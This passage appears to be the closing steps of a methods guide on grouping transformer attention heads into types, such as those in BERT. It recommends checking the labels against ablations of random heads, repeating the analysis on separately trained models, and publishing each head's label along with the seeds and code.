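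6. **Test the groups on outside evidence.** Compare ablations of each type with ablations of random heads from the same layers, and check whether the labels predict the damage better than the features alone. Include a case with a known difference, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, so that a negative result is informative. This can rule out labels that add nothing to the measurements behind them. Repeating the analysis on a model trained from another random start can rule out types peculiar to one training run.

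7. **Release the label of every head.** Include the labels for each k, the feature vectors, the random seeds and the code. Other researchers can then compare the groups with their own and ablate exactly the same heads. They can also detect simple reporting errors, such as the probable misprint in the share of diagonal heads in BERT.
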